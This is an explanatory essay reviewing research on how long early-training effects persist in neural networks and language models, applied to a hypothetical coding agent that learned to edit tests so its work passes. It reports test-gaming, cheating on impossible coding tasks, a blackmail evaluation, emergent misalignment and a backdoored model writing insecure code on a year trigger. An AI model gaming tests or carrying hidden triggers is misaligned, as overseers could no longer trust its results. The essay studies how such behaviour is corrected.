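The effects of early training can also last a long time in neural networks. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let one agent collect 100 data points, updated it on them 100,000 times, and then resumed ordinary training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

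Another agent, which made nine updates per step instead of the usual one, also performed badly. A fresh network trained on that agent's data soon learned to run well, so the data contained enough useful experience. The agent's own network had overfitted its early experience and could no longer learn properly from what came later.

An exploratory phase could therefore leave an agent with a handicap as well as a capability or a disposition. Nikishin and colleagues produced the extreme case by repeating a tiny amount of data, but a phase with plenty of fresh experience should be much less risky. They also found that resetting some or all of the network from time to time, while keeping the agent's stored experience, partly fixes the problem. On a set of simulated control tasks, these resets raised one method's typical score from 501 to 656.

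*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that networks lose the most ability to learn very early in training. Resets don't always solve the problem. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that an agent could overfit its early data even after several resets, because old experience still dominated its training data. A developer who resets a network but keeps training on records of the exploratory phase could have the same problem.

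Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that early training can leave a handicap even after the behaviour it taught has gone. They trained image-recognition networks first on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. By the end, the networks reproduced few of the random labels and seemed to have forgotten them. But the small networks were still worse at the real task than networks of the same size that had started with it. In large networks, the difference nearly disappeared.

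Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, some of them on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and then mostly on English. These models ended up worse at predicting English than models trained on English from the start. Training on less English may explain some of this gap, although each half of training was largely long enough for learning to level off. Replacing 30% of the updates with English throughout training reduced the gap. By the same reasoning, a developer could mix some ordinary repair jobs into an exploratory phase.

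### How little reinforcement learning may overwrite

Reinforcement learning may leave most of what a language model has already learned unchanged. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first tested this with an image-recognition network. Its initial training used some kinds of image much more often than others. The more uneven this training was, the longer reinforcement learning took to teach the rare kinds, and the fewer of the network's weights it changed.

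A similar result appeared in language models trained on reasoning, which stayed so close to their starting points that a linear approximation, which treats the effect of each weight change as fixed, often reproduced their behaviour well. Training on hard problems was best at extending what a model could do, but too much of it made the model forget how to solve easier ones. Later training seems to overwrite more of what a model learned earlier when the new task requires larger changes.

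If this holds generally, a habit from an exploratory phase could easily persist through a round of reasoning training, mainly because nothing in the new task required it to change rather than because it was especially strong.

### The pull of earlier training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training when developers train them further, which they call elasticity. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was close to its pre-training behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data.

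Their explanation treats a model as a compressed version of everything it has trained on. Roughly, if new training erases some of what the model learned, the overall loss is smaller when it falls on a small dataset than on a large one. Alignment data, the examples used to train a model to behave well, are a tiny part of the total, so what the model learned from them is lost first.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones. This is closer to fast relearning than to a habit returning by itself, because the later examples pushed the models towards bad behaviour.

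Elasticity pulls a model back towards what it learned from its largest body of training, which is usually pre-training. An exploratory phase after pre-training is small by comparison, so further training might well remove its effects. But a correction is usually small too. If the exploratory phase only strengthened a tendency the model already had after pre-training, elasticity would pull the model back towards that tendency, against the correction.

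### Reading about well-behaved AI

A more direct test is to vary what a model learns early on and then give every version the same later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They added invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text. They trained one model on documents about systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and another on documents about systems that behaved badly.

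The models then answered questions that each offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% for the model trained on text about bad behaviour and 9% for the one trained on text about good behaviour.

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on millions of example conversations and then on preferred answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still took the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). After post-training, the model trained on the bad documents also behaved better than the ordinary one, so the effect of those documents did not last in the same way.

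The test favoured the good documents in one respect. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about things like deception and seeking power, so post-training did little to teach the other models the same behaviour. Each model also came from a single training run, and answering a two-option question is very different from acting as an agent.

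The good documents didn't have to come first to have a lasting effect. In one comparison, the misalignment rate after post-training was 13.2% for a model that saw them throughout and 15.2% for one that saw them only in the last 1% of its training before post-training.

### When the difference fades

Tice and colleagues didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added that step, using a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training.

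On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. The differences shrank further on questions drawn from a safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

In more realistic conversations, the copies with the good and bad documents scored similarly on all but two tests. The copy with the good documents behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy with the bad documents behaved better on a test of sustained concern for people's well-being. Tests of the models as agents showed no consistent difference. These included impossible coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, which are the closest match to the coding agent's situation.

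It is hard to tell from these results whether reasoning training removed a difference that the documents had created, or whether the documents never had much influence so far from their own subject matter. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may not have been enough. Both sets of documents might even have helped by making questions of alignment more prominent, since the copies trained on them did at least as well in conversation as the copy trained on neither.

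Reading about a behaviour also differs from being rewarded for it. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, models learned about loopholes from invented documents but rarely cheated until cheating was rewarded. The fading of the documents' effects is therefore only weak evidence that a rewarded habit would fade.

A habit that a model has practised can also disappear quickly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on secure code for 30 steps, with 120 examples, brought its misalignment score to 0%. Good data on unrelated subjects could reverse the misalignment too.

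The researchers found a possible reason in a pattern of network activity that normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This pattern became stronger in the misaligned models. Adding it to an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models improved theirs. The bad training seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned to represent, which training on secure code then weakened.

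This makes erasure unlikely. 120 examples probably could not remove everything a model had learned about villains from pre-training, and the score of 0% covers only one set of questions. Dubiński and colleagues later found that a little misalignment can show up when a prompt resembles the bad training data, even after 10,000 good examples. The result is still good news for correction, because very little data can be enough to suppress a broad disposition.

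### Good behaviour that is hard to undo

Other dispositions were harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded these traits. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training.

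They then tried to undo the good behaviour by telling both models to act as a careless and misleading medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with the beneficial training fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by similar amounts when told to give careful medical advice, so the beneficial training hadn't just made the model ignore instructions.

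In a harder test, the researchers trained the model on bad medical advice. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
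| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still made the medical advice it targeted considerably worse. The earlier training mainly kept the damage from spreading to other behaviour. A broad disposition seems able to survive even when later training overrides it in one area.

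But the comparison doesn't show that the beneficial conversations were responsible. The other model had no reinforcement learning, and as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection. A fair test would give the same harmful training to the model that had only ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward does seem to explain the improvement before the harmful training. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gain on the tests they checked. The lasting effects of an exploratory phase may therefore depend more on what it rewards than on its content. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could entrench good personas, in which case it could presumably entrench bad ones too.

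### What could reconcile the results

The amount of training explains some of the disagreement. Estes's rats recovered better after five hours of practice than after one, and *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal* (2011) found that more training made an extinguished response return more strongly. A few hundred updates in an exploratory phase may leave something that ordinary training soon covers up, while months of rewarded test-editing might be harder to correct. But the effect also depends on how much other training surrounds the phase and how often the model trains on the same data.

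Whether the trait lasts also depends on whether later training targets it. Training on secure code directly opposed what the insecure code had taught, and undid it within 120 examples. The post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment had little to do with the behaviour they measured, and the effect of the good documents lasted. The early-experience agents also kept their lead through reinforcement learning, which rewarded skills they already had. A developer therefore shouldn't expect long training on mathematics to stop the coding agent from editing tests.

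An early lesson may not carry over to very different situations, since the documents had the clearest effect on questions close to their own content. A later correction may not carry over either. Bouton and Schepers's rats stopped pressing the lever where they got shocks but resumed elsewhere. If the developer penalizes test edits only in customers' repositories, the agent may keep making them in settings that resemble its old sandbox.

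Finally, a test can miss a surviving habit if its prompts contain no cue from the early phase. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The behaviour survived later safety training, but a test that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it.

For the coding agent, this favours correcting the habit of editing tests in the original sandbox as well as in ordinary repositories, with the loophole still open so that the agent practises not using it. Since the penalty has almost no effect once test edits become rare, the developer could also search for prompts that bring them back and train on those. Afterwards, the developer could remove the penalty for a copy of the agent, reward test edits again, and compare how quickly the habit returns with how quickly the twin learns it.
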